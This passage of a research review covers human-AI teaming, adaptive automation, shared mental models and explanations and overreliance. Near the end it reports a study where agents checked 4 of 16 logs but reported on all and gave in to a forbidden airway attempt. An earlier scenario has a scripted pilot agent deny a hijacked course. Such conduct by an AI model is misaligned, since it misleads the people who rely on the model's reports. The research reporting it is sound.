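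### Pooled results from earlier experiments

Researchers tested automation that switches on and off well before language-model agents existed. Johnson (2025) recounts several of these experiments in *Teaming With Technology*. In a 2004 study by Kaber and Endsley, periods of adaptive automation helped people with a secondary monitoring task, while performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation. In 2011, De Visser and Parasuraman reported that people supervising robots had less workload when an aid came on only at busy moments than when it was always on or absent. People also came to trust the intermittent aid more than the constant one. In 2012, by contrast, Sauer and colleagues found no clear advantage for any one arrangement under low stress.

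Many other experiments compared fixed levels of automation. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of them. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely this order matched the order of the results. Their score ranges from 1, when the two orders match perfectly, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Average rank correlation with more automation |
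|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | −0.24 |

More automation helped with routine work but made recovery from failure worse. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, which is also where Rieth expects people to lose their sense of competence. For the drone operator, the harm would be most likely when software moves from marking vehicles on a map to selecting which one to follow.

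Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. In a response to Kaber, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that a complex system's behaviour emerges from the whole. If so, a rank correlation from a desktop task would be a poor basis for choosing the level of automation in a particular nuclear control room. Their objection seems weaker against the general warning about recovery from failure, because Bainbridge had reached it by thinking about real plants and flight decks.

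Johnson's own meta-analysis seems to be the most direct source on whether changing autonomy during the work avoids this trade-off. It covers 35 experiments from 2000 to 2025 and reports benefits from flexible automation of about 0.35 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) for task performance, 0.30 for safety and handling failures, 0.50 for workload and 0.40 for trust. Johnson concludes that flexible automation can reduce the harm that Onnasch and colleagues found at high levels of automation.

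These figures deserve little weight. Johnson gives all of them as approximate, and the confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 on either side. Three outcomes measured in different ways would almost never have identical margins. Johnson promises statistics in the method section on how much results differed between experiments, but the results section doesn't include them or list the 35 experiments, so readers can't easily check the calculation.

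The comparison is also too broad. It combines adaptive and adaptable autonomy, and compares both with either fixed automation or no automation. If a flexible system beats working by hand, the benefit may come from the automation rather than its flexibility. Johnson reports, without giving figures, that systems triggered by the operator's state had the largest benefits and those triggered by poor performance the smallest. That order is plausible, since people may resent software that takes over whenever they make a mistake, but it needs better evidence.

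Johnson also observes, independently of the pooled figures, that none of the experiments measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards, and one of these found a slight decline after adaptive automation. Bainbridge raised the worry about lost practice more than forty years ago, but it has hardly been tested for systems that change their autonomy.

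### Small groups, simulators and short sessions

The Army experiments had 24 and 17 participants. Small studies can miss real effects, and they tend to overestimate the significant effects they find, because a modest estimate would not have reached significance. The η² of 0.58 for handovers and situation awareness would probably be smaller in a larger group. The aviators were nearly all men, with an average age of about 39 and more than 2,000 flight hours, so younger pilots might respond differently.

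The larger experiments have the opposite weakness. Zhang's participants had a personal stake in their own secrets, but they knew that no real colleague would read them. The drone volunteers had only ten minutes of instruction and a three-minute practice mission. The study of 126 air traffic controllers best combines sample size and expertise, but it used a simplified online task. In none of these studies could a missed error hurt anyone, and people may check more carefully when errors can cause harm.

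The greatest limitation of these experiments is probably how short they are. Participants spent 20 minutes with the automation in Ranes's trials, 40 in Vogl's and 20 with the drones. That is too short for boredom, loss of skill or the trust that grows over months of good service to develop. Researchers also have to make the software fail often to see any effect in so little time. The drone software mislabelled one target in 12. If it mislabelled one in 1,000, a participant would see a wrong label about once in 42 missions, and researchers would need weeks to find out, with the same kind of experiment, whether anybody still noticed.

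People also keep checking because errors are frequent, so operators of more reliable software could well miss a larger share of errors than these participants did. The total harm might still be smaller, because there would be far fewer errors. Vogl and colleagues want to continue in more realistic simulators and then in aircraft, including the laboratory's research Black Hawk helicopter. Vibration and movement in the aircraft will make eye tracking harder.

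## Experiments on shared mental models between people and agents

Researchers can change an agent's autonomy by editing a setting, but to change a mental model they have to teach someone something and check that they learned it. Few experiments both teach and check. Some teach people about the agent but measure only team performance. Others count misunderstandings without trying to change them, so they can show that misunderstandings accompany poor performance but not that misunderstandings cause it.

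### An aircraft crew with an artificial pilot

In one series of experiments, a crew of three flies a simulated drone and photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot the speed and altitude limits near each target. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees on an altitude and airspeed with the photographer, who has to match them to the camera's zoom and shutter speed. The photographer then takes the picture and reports whether it is good enough. The crew communicates by text chat, and nobody can photograph a target alone because each member has information that the others need.

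In an early version, the pilot was a computer program with a limited vocabulary. Crews with this program performed as well as all-human crews but communicated and coordinated less well, according to McNeese, Demir and colleagues in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019). Working with the program also seems to have made the two people share less information and become less adaptable, as if they were copying it. Johnson, Demir and colleagues describe evidence of this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021).

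For their own experiment, McNeese and colleagues replaced the program with an experimenter in another room, who followed a script and imitated the program's vocabulary. The 44 participants, in 22 crews, believed the pilot was artificial. This *Wizard of Oz* method lets researchers stage an agent's failures at planned times. Over ten missions, displays failed and the pilot misunderstood messages. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack sent the drone towards enemy territory while the pilot denied it.

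Low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than the other crews did, and trust in the pilot fell over time at every level of performance. The link between trust and performance is only a correlation, and poor results may have lowered trust rather than the reverse. Low- and medium-performing crews also trusted their human teammates less, which suggests that failure made people more critical of everyone. The final questionnaire may exaggerate the fall in trust, because crews filled it in right after the mission with the cyberattack. The trust ratings don't measure mental models, because they don't cover what people expected the pilot to do next.

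### Training 30 crews

Johnson and colleagues used the same task to test whether training could help crews cope with failures. They gave ten crews each kind of training, through a slideshow and one practice mission:

- **Control training** covered the basic task and the controls.
- **Coordination training** also explained what information each teammate had and encouraged people to share it. In the practice mission, the pilot waited only 20 seconds before sending or requesting essential information, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups.
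- **Trust-calibration training** warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. In the practice mission, the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told people to send the message again.

Each crew then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures in the last four. Johnson and colleagues made two predictions, both wrong: that coordination training would help with equipment failures, such as a blank screen or a broken chat link, and that calibration training would help with the pilot's own failures.

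| Outcome | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming equipment failures | No different from control | No different from control |
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better than control | No clear benefit |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better than control | Not clearly different from either group |
| Information offered per request | Higher than both other groups | No different from control |
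| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" at the end | No different from control | Higher than both other groups |

The fourth outcome is the *anticipation ratio*, the number of messages that give information divided by the number that ask for it. A crew has a high ratio if, for example, the navigator sends the altitude limit before the pilot asks for it. Shared mental model theory predicts this behaviour, but the researchers did not measure anyone's mental model. One of them, Cooke, sees team cognition as interaction, and on that view the messages are themselves the thing to measure.

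Johnson and colleagues attribute the benefit to the pilot's example in the practice mission. If they are right, 40 minutes with a teammate that acted promptly improved hours of later work, even though the pilot had gone back to its slower script. But the slides also taught people what their teammates knew, which is part of a team mental model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the example from that of the lesson. Designers should probably provide both, since both are easy to provide.

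The analysis of efficiency seems to have treated over 900 targets as independent observations, although they came from only 30 crews. A crew that is fast at one target will usually be fast at the next, so the efficiency result is less certain than the reported significance test implies.

It is also doubtful that the calibration training calibrated trust. The pilot had the same scripted failures in every group, so higher trust is better calibrated only if the other groups trusted the pilot too little. Scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence did not differ significantly between groups. Participants again gave their final ratings just after a cyberattack in which the pilot sent deceptive messages, when a fall in trust might have been sensible. The advice to keep repeating messages suited two of the pilot's three failures, but in the third, the cyberattack,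 the crew had to report the pilot through an outside channel.

### A shared list of strengths and weaknesses

Another way to give a person and an agent a common model is to write it down. He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction of Thoughts*, had 40 students sort distorted pictures into 20 categories, with help from an image-recognition program. Some of the pictures were silhouettes, for example, and others were blurred, rotated or cropped. The students took part in three stages, at least a day apart:

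1. They labelled 120 pictures alone, saw the correct answers and listed the kinds they found hard. The program also labelled the pictures and calculated its accuracy for each kind.
2. They labelled 180 pictures with the program's answers available. After the first 30, a warning sign marked the kinds that the student thought a person should handle.
3. They labelled another 180 pictures, but the warning signs now followed a list that combined the student's view with the program's.

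The teams updated these lists after every 30 pictures. The more successful of two rules for combining the lists kept only the conditions that both the person and the agent had named. If a drone operator wanted to handle flags "at dusk, among trees" and the software proposed "at dusk, in rain", the combined entry would be "at dusk". The operator would then check every flag at dusk, which is more work but safer than checking only the flags that meet all three conditions.

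Teams were most accurate with the combined list, less accurate with the student's list, and least accurate with only the program's answers. With the combined list, students spent over 30% less time per picture than when they worked alone, and nearly 25% less than when they saw the program's answers without a list. The program was very poor on rotated silhouettes with altered textures, and students did worse there with its answers than without them, but the warning signs in the lists removed much of that harm.

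For the last 30 pictures of the third stage, students saw only the kinds of picture on the combined list, and the program labelled the rest by itself. Teams were still more accurate than when students had checked every picture without a list. A good description of where an agent fails can therefore let people give it more autonomy on other cases, at least when the agent's weaknesses stay the same.

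However, everyone used the combined list last, after practising with hundreds of pictures. He and colleagues concluded from a pilot study that they could ignore learning, but half the students should have used the combined list before their own. The combined list may also have helped because it was more accurate, rather than because both sides had contributed to it. The program based its part on measured accuracy, and when He and colleagues compared each list with the best possible division of work, the combined list came closer. A group that followed the program's list alone would have shown whether negotiation added anything.

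Students rated their confidence in the division of work at 4.97 out of 7 with the combined list and 4.33 with their own. They also said they better understood when they and the program were likely to make mistakes with the combined list. But the list was on the screen throughout, and nobody tested what the students could predict without it. So the experiment manipulated an external record of the team's abilities, which is useful but isn't quite a mental model.

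### Errors that people can predict

A list helps only if an agent's errors fall into kinds a person can recognise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term *error boundary* for the division between the cases an agent gets right and those it gets wrong. They tested which boundaries people learn most easily.

Online workers watched objects on a simulated assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The experimenters made the rule for defects random so that workers could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

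One worker's choices show how this happened. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to overrule Marvin on those too, the worker wrongly accepted its answer on another small red one. The worker took about 45 objects to realise that colour was irrelevant.

Workers earned more when a single rule described Marvin's errors (such as "red squares") than when it took two ("red squares or small circles"). They also earned more when the objects had fewer features. If Marvin was sometimes right about the error-prone objects but never wrong about others, workers still improved with practice. When Marvin also made errors on 15% of the other objects, only about half the workers chose the best action, and that share barely rose with practice.

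Bansal and colleagues conclude that people found this last boundary hard to learn, but the payments may explain part of the result. Accepting an answer earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent when Marvin is right 85% of the time, and 4 cents when Marvin is always right. Workers who pressed the button every time therefore gave up little, and some may have decided that learning the boundary wasn't worth the effort. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers from the results to exclude people who weren't trying, but some of those workers may have tried and failed.

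Under the same payments, an agent whose errors are predictable can be worth as much as a more accurate agent whose errors are random. Suppose Marvin judges 100 objects and is wrong about exactly the 20 small circles. A worker who knows this accepts the other 80 answers and earns 320 cents. If the errors were random, a worker who accepted every answer would need Marvin to be 96% accurate to earn the same (96 × 4 − 4 × 16 = 320). The comparison depends on the large penalty and on the worker having a reliable way to handle the remaining cases. Knowing that the software can't identify vehicles at dusk is less useful to a drone operator who can't identify them either.

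Bansal and colleagues inferred people's mental models from their choices. Researchers can also ask people directly. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), players reported after each game when they thought each AI adviser had been wrong. Using both methods would let researchers distinguish someone who misunderstood the agent from someone who understood it but chose badly.

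People may pay more attention to how often an agent fails than to what the failures have in common. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw an AI make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams. They used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment did not test whether participants could learn a pattern in the errors, which the paper recommends for later work. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that few studies have compared patterns of AI errors.

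### Why a better agent can make a worse team

People who have learned an agent's weaknesses may lose that advantage when a company updates the agent. Bansal and colleagues describe a 2019 companion experiment in which an update that made the AI more accurate could still reduce the team's performance, because the new version failed in cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose a worker has learned to overrule Marvin on small circles. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 90%. In one version of the update, Marvin gets all the small circles right but is now wrong about ten large squares. In the other, it is still wrong about ten small red circles but makes no new errors. The table gives the earnings from 100 objects under the payments above.

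| Version of Marvin | Accuracy | Earnings with the old rule | Earnings after learning the new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 320 cents | – |
| New errors on large squares | 90% | 120 cents | 360 cents |
| Fewer errors on small circles | 90% | 320 cents | 360 cents |

The worker doesn't benefit from the corrected small circles at first, because they still press the button for every one. But each new error immediately costs them 20 cents (the 4 cents a correct answer would have earned plus the 16-cent penalty). With the first update, the worker earns 200 cents less than with the old version for every 100 objects they handle under the old rule. After learning the new errors, they gain only 40 cents per 100 objects, so making up that loss takes another 500 objects.

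*Backward compatibility* measures this problem as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It is 70 out of 80 (87.5%) for the first update and 100% for the second, although the two updates are equally accurate. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers penalise new errors on cases the old version got right when they train an update. They also suggest that a slightly less accurate model may be the better choice if its errors are easier to predict.

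Refusing every update that creates a new error would keep people working with an inferior agent, and a large improvement soon outweighs the drawbacks of relearning how the agent behaves. In high-stakes work, though, operators may learn about a new error only from an accident, so it seems safer to lower the agent's autonomy after an update, show operators the kinds of cases that have changed and let them practise. Developers can find many of those cases by running both versions on the same test set.

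### Knowing how the agent works

Learning when an agent fails is different from learning how it works. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some first read a description of what the assistant did, while others read about how it worked. The second group understood the system better and judged it more usable, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Perhaps understanding the mechanism made people feel they had less to check, though the abstract doesn't establish why. Few experiments have both manipulated people's mental models of an AI and found that the better-informed group performed worse.

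Knowledge about the whole team may be more useful. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) report that operators with a model of the team found the work less demanding and judged the relative competence of two agents more accurately when there was a conflict. These operators also accepted more of the AI's suggestions, which is an improvement only if the extra suggestions they accepted were right.

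People also run their own tests of an AI. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants gave the AI a role when the right move seemed obvious, to see what it would do before relying on it for harder moves. The study recommends giving people low-risk opportunities for such tests. A drone operator could similarly start a shift by giving the software a few images with known answers. Good results on easy images are little evidence of how well the software performs at dusk, so the tests should include conditions in which it is likely to fail.

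### Finding mismatches in conversation

Questionnaires interrupt the work, so some researchers now use language models to look for misunderstandings in what teammates say. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, distinguish four kinds of mismatch:

- **Contradiction.** The operator believes that drone 3 is north of the ridge, while the analyst believes that it is south.
- **Omission.** The operator knows that drone 3 has lost its signal, but the analyst doesn't.
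- **False belief.** The operator thinks that drone 3 is circling, but it is flying home.
- **Unsupported belief.** The analyst thinks that a truck is behind the trees, and nobody has evidence for or against it.

They applied this scheme to 20 pairs of people, with no AI teammate. One person had written descriptions of objects in a video-game landscape, and the other had the binoculars needed to find them. Each pair played for 32 minutes, and a language model found 1,447 mismatches across all the pairs, or about 72 per pair. Most were omissions, partly because the design gave the two people different information, and not every omission is a problem.

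Pairs with many mismatches in the first three levels of the game tended to have many in the fourth (a correlation of 0.56). Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may show only that some pairs consistently have more mismatches than others. The evidence linking mismatches to performance is much weaker because it comes from only two pairs. The pair with fewer mismatches scored 8 out of 19, and the other scored 5. Two pairs can't establish a relationship, although Kowalyshyn and Scheutz present the comparison as validation of their method.

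Language models may also not be able to track beliefs well enough from speech. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) tested three models of the time on six conversations between a person searching a building and a person directing the search from a map, using video to establish what each person could see. The models handled simple exchanges but made systematic errors when they reasoned about space or interpreted hesitant speech. For the 2026 study, the researchers used a model that they describe as matching human annotators.

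Even a perfect model would miss what people see but don't mention. If the operator and analyst know each other well enough to coordinate silently, a program that reads only their conversation might report omissions where their understanding is best. With an AI teammate, the program could at least check the conversation against the agent's log.

An agent that recognises a problem may still not act on it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) attributes some failures of language-model agents to poor awareness of the team, such as not seeking information that a teammate had or missing why a teammate had gone quiet. But in 62% of the failures by the most advanced models, the model had noticed the problem. In conflict tests, models objected at least once in 86% of the 1,031 runs in which they eventually gave in and failed. In one hospital scenario,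 a teammate asked for a forbidden fourth attempt at opening a patient's airway.

A better model of the team would not by itself fix those failures. Agents can also mislead the people who rely on their reports. In one example from the same study, an agent checked 4 of 16 logs but reported on all of them. An operator who believed the report would be wrong about what the agent had done, however well they understood its abilities.

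## Experiments on explanations and reliance

An operator who doubts an agent's answer can ask it for reasons. The hope is that right answers will come with sound reasons and that weak reasons will expose wrong answers. Researchers have tested this with written arguments, highlighted words, heat maps, similar past cases and links to sources. These explanations concern a single answer, whereas the aviators' display showed the software's state. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a stated reason may not be what produced the answer. The experiments therefore test how explanations affect people, not whether they accurately describe how the AI works.

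### Two ratios

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures underreliance by how often people whose initial answer was wrong switch to correct advice (*relative AI reliance*). It measures overreliance by how often people whose initial answer was right keep it despite wrong advice (*relative self-reliance*).

Suppose a drone operator classifies 100 images alone and then sees the software's answers. Both are right about 50 images and both are wrong about 10. Only the software is right about another 30, and only the operator is right about the last 10. So the operator's accuracy is 60% and the software's is 80%. The table shows what might happen if the software added an explanation to each answer.

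| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice (30 cases) | 15 (50%) | 21 (70%) |
| Resists wrong advice (10 cases) | 8 (80%) | 5 (50%) |
| Right final answers (100 cases) | 73 | 76 |

The explanations lead to six more corrected errors and three new ones, so accuracy rises, but the operator gets worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, the operator gives way to right advice 50% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. Explanations narrow that gap from 30 percentage points to 20. If each new error did more than twice as much harm as each corrected one, the team would be better off without explanations.

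The result also depends on how accurate the software is. If it were only as accurate as the operator, with each of them right in 15 of their 30 disagreements, the same ratios would lower the number of correct answers from 64.5 to 63.

In Schemmer's own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A program gave advice, and for half of the participants it also highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction. The program was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked 16 reviews for each person so that its advice was correct for half of them. Highlights made people more likely to switch to correct advice (38.9%, compared with 29.6% without highlights). People resisted wrong advice 69.5% of the time with highlights and 71.9% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

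People without highlights resisted wrong advice in 71.9% of cases, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they could recognise it. That seems too generous. They switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases and to right advice in 29.6%, so they could hardly tell the two apart and were mostly reluctant to switch. With highlights, the figures were 30.5% and 38.9%, but the study is too small to be confident that the gap really widened. Participants were also only about 55% accurate without advice, where guessing would give 50%, so many of their right first answers were probably lucky.

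### Medical students and written explanations

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much clearer pattern. In the experiment, 257 Chinese medical students each chose treatments for 15 patients, making 3,855 decisions in total. For each patient, they spread 100 points over five treatments, saw advice from GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and then spread the points again. Their pay depended on how many points they put on the right treatment. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of the cases, while the students had scored 61.7% in a preliminary test. About half of the students saw a written explanation with the advice.

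When the advice was right, explanations raised the average share of points on the right treatment from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered the share from 14.3% to 9.4%. The overall gain was 3.3 percentage points, because the advice was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. The effects were much larger when the student and the AI had disagreed.

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Points on the right treatment, no explanation | With explanation |
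|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These average shares of points are not quite Schemmer's ratios, but they can be read in much the same way. An explanation moved students about 14 points towards the AI whether or not the AI was right. Even without an explanation, students who had started with the right treatment left only 35.7% of their points on it after wrong advice. Much of the harm therefore came from the advice itself and would have happened without the explanations.

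Skilled but unsure students did worst with explanations. They gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice but lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice. Less skilled but confident students gained 9.9 points overall. The subgroups are small, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the direction makes sense because people who are usually right have more right answers to lose.

Khanna and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show uncertainty. Some students saw one recommended treatment, and others saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. After wrong advice, explanations lowered the share of points that students put on the right treatment by 3.1 percentage points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 with probabilities. The paper concludes that probabilities make the harm from explanations worse, but the standard errors (2.1 and 2.4 percentage points) are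 too large to establish that the two drops differ. The larger drop also started from a higher level, and students who saw both probabilities and an explanation still put 11.6% of their points on the right treatment, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation and an explanation. Probabilities seem to have given some protection against wrong advice, which explanations partly removed.

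### The average and the errors

If the gains and losses per case stayed the same, explanations like these would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time (4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9)). Any AI worth consulting is right more often than that, and current models make fewer errors than GPT-4o did, so explanations will usually look helpful on average.

Explanations look worse if the person is there to catch errors. Under the rule that an agent should ask when *p* × *d* × *H* > *c*, the value of a check is proportional to *d*, the chance that the person catches an error. If the share of points on the right treatment after wrong advice is a rough stand-in for *d*, explanations cut *d* by about a third. If the expected harm from an unchecked action is 100, a check would prevent about 14 without an explanation and 9 with one. A hospital might reasonably provide explanations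 if it wants the best average diagnosis, and leave them out if it employs the doctor as a safeguard against the AI's errors.

### Laypeople and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation for the same AI predictions. In the experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the image regions that mattered most, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could analyse images.

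| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Plus heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Plus written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The order is the same in both columns, so explanations that helped more when the AI's prediction was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This is what would happen if people were simply following the AI more. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and the written ones were persuasive even when they were rated low. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

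A second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease themselves. AI advice raised their accuracy considerably, and wrong advice barely lowered it. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Xu says that experts can test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

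That is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions. So in the whole experiment, wrong predictions could have led doctors away from a right answer at most a few dozen times. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the doctors did.

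It is also unclear whether explanations helped or hindered the doctors. Zewe reports that they did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points, compared with 18 with a written explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which could help them decide when to seek a second opinion.

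Xu and colleagues also varied the order, with some people diagnosing each photograph before they saw the AI's prediction and others seeing the prediction from the start. Among doctors with written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's prediction first. With about 19 doctors in each group, that is a difference of about four people. If the effect is real, Schemmer's ratios, which require people to answer first, would understate overreliance in workplaces where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

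*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues looked for features of an answer that reduce people's reliance on it only when it is wrong. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. These people looked for sources and became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers prepared in advance and attributed to an imaginary language model called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

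Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contained a contradiction than if it had a consistent explanation or none.

The finding about sources is more useful than the one about contradictions, because designers can add links but shouldn't add contradictions. They could highlight contradictions that occur naturally, as Kim and colleagues suggest. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. A wrong answer can also be consistent. If newer models contradict themselves less often, people will have fewer warnings about the errors that remain.

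Seeing either sources or explanations also made people more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. That may do little harm when a source exposes an error, but people who read a fluent explanation of a wrong answer lose another chance to discover the mistake.

### Do explanations persuade by seeming competent?

One account of these results is that an explanation, whatever its content, makes the AI look competent, so people follow its advice more. Khanna and colleagues model this mathematically. A rational student who knows that the AI is right 73% of the time should give its advice a certain weight, and an explanation multiplies that weight by a factor that grows with how convincing the explanation sounds. They assume that explanations of right and wrong advice sound equally convincing.

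They then inferred from each student's points how accurate a rational student would have to think the AI was. Explanations raised this implied accuracy from 83.9% to 88.2% when the AI was right and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tried to measure the steps in between. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half also saw how much each of the car's features had pushed the prediction up or down. The AI was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was wrong about half the cars.

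On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one once and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers slightly less accurate. Matschak and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which explanations make the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduces switching to wrong answers (a coefficient of −0.26). But perceived transparency also increases trust in the AI's competence and leads people to hold the AI responsible for the outcome, and together these increase such switching by more (0.43).

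The experiment randomly assigned only the explanations. People rated their trust and said who was responsible only after the task, so having followed the AI often may have led them to call it competent or responsible for the result. The ratings of transparency and trust were also so closely correlated (0.77) that their separate effects in the model are hard to estimate. Explanations had a correlation of 0.04 with switching to right advice and 0.11 with switching to wrong advice. With 200 people, neither can be distinguished from zero.

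Ratings of trust hardly rose when people saw explanations. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, although people with highlights switched to correct advice more often. In the car experiment, the correlation between explanations and trust was only 0.10. These results count against the idea that explanations work by making the AI look competent. They don't refute it, because questionnaires are a poor measure of trust's influence on behaviour, as the experiments with Army aviators suggest. Perhaps an explanation mainly makes one answer seem right, without changing what people think of the AI in general.

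### Or do they help when checking is cheap?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to rely on an AI by weighing effort against likely benefit, though not necessarily consciously. They can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer sufficiently easier.

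For example, suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and an error costs the person 50, so that accepting an answer unchecked has an expected cost of 10. A person who chooses the cheapest option would behave as follows:

| | Effort of doing the task alone | Effort of checking the explanation | Choice without an explanation | Choice with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 8 | 8 | Does the task | Does the task or checks |
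| Hard task, clear explanation | 30 | 8 | Accepts unchecked | Checks |
| Hard task, difficult explanation | 30 | 25 | Accepts unchecked | Accepts unchecked |

The explanation makes a difference only in the middle row. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, the explanation was about as demanding to read as the passage people were being asked about.

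Five studies tested the account with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because following a proposed route is usually much easier than finding one. In easy mazes, people overrelied on the AI equally with and without explanations. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to understand. People also overrelied less when a right answer earned more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

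The effect of money is difficult to explain if overreliance is just a bias that explanations trigger. It also suggests that people may stop reading an agent's explanations carefully once the agent becomes more reliable, unless the harm from an error is large enough to justify the effort. If the AI in the example were wrong 2% of the time instead of 20%, the expected loss from accepting an answer unchecked would fall from 10 to 1, and a check that took an effort of 8 would no longer be worthwhile.

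### How the accounts fit the results

The effort needed to check an answer is a good explanation for why sources help. A link lets people test a difficult factual answer without doing all the research themselves. A contradiction takes even less effort to spot, because a reader can notice it without knowing anything about the subject. Differences in expertise also fit this explanation, since a doctor can check a claim about a rash more easily than a layperson can.

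But the effort of checking doesn't fully explain why explanations so often make overreliance worse. If an explanation is too hard to check, people should ignore it and be misled about as often as before. Yet the medical students, the laypeople with photographs and Kim's participants were misled more often when they were given explanations, even though the students were paid for accuracy.

The accounts are compatible if people do make a quick check, but of something that doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In an example from Khanna and colleagues, the AI recommends a drug for a 68-year-old man who has had a heart attack. In its explanation, it repeats his blood test results, compares them with the recommended limits and says that one kind of drug should take priority. A student can easily confirm that the results match the case description, and doing so makes the answer more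 convincing. But judging whether that drug should take priority is as hard as it was without the explanation, because that is the question the student was asked.

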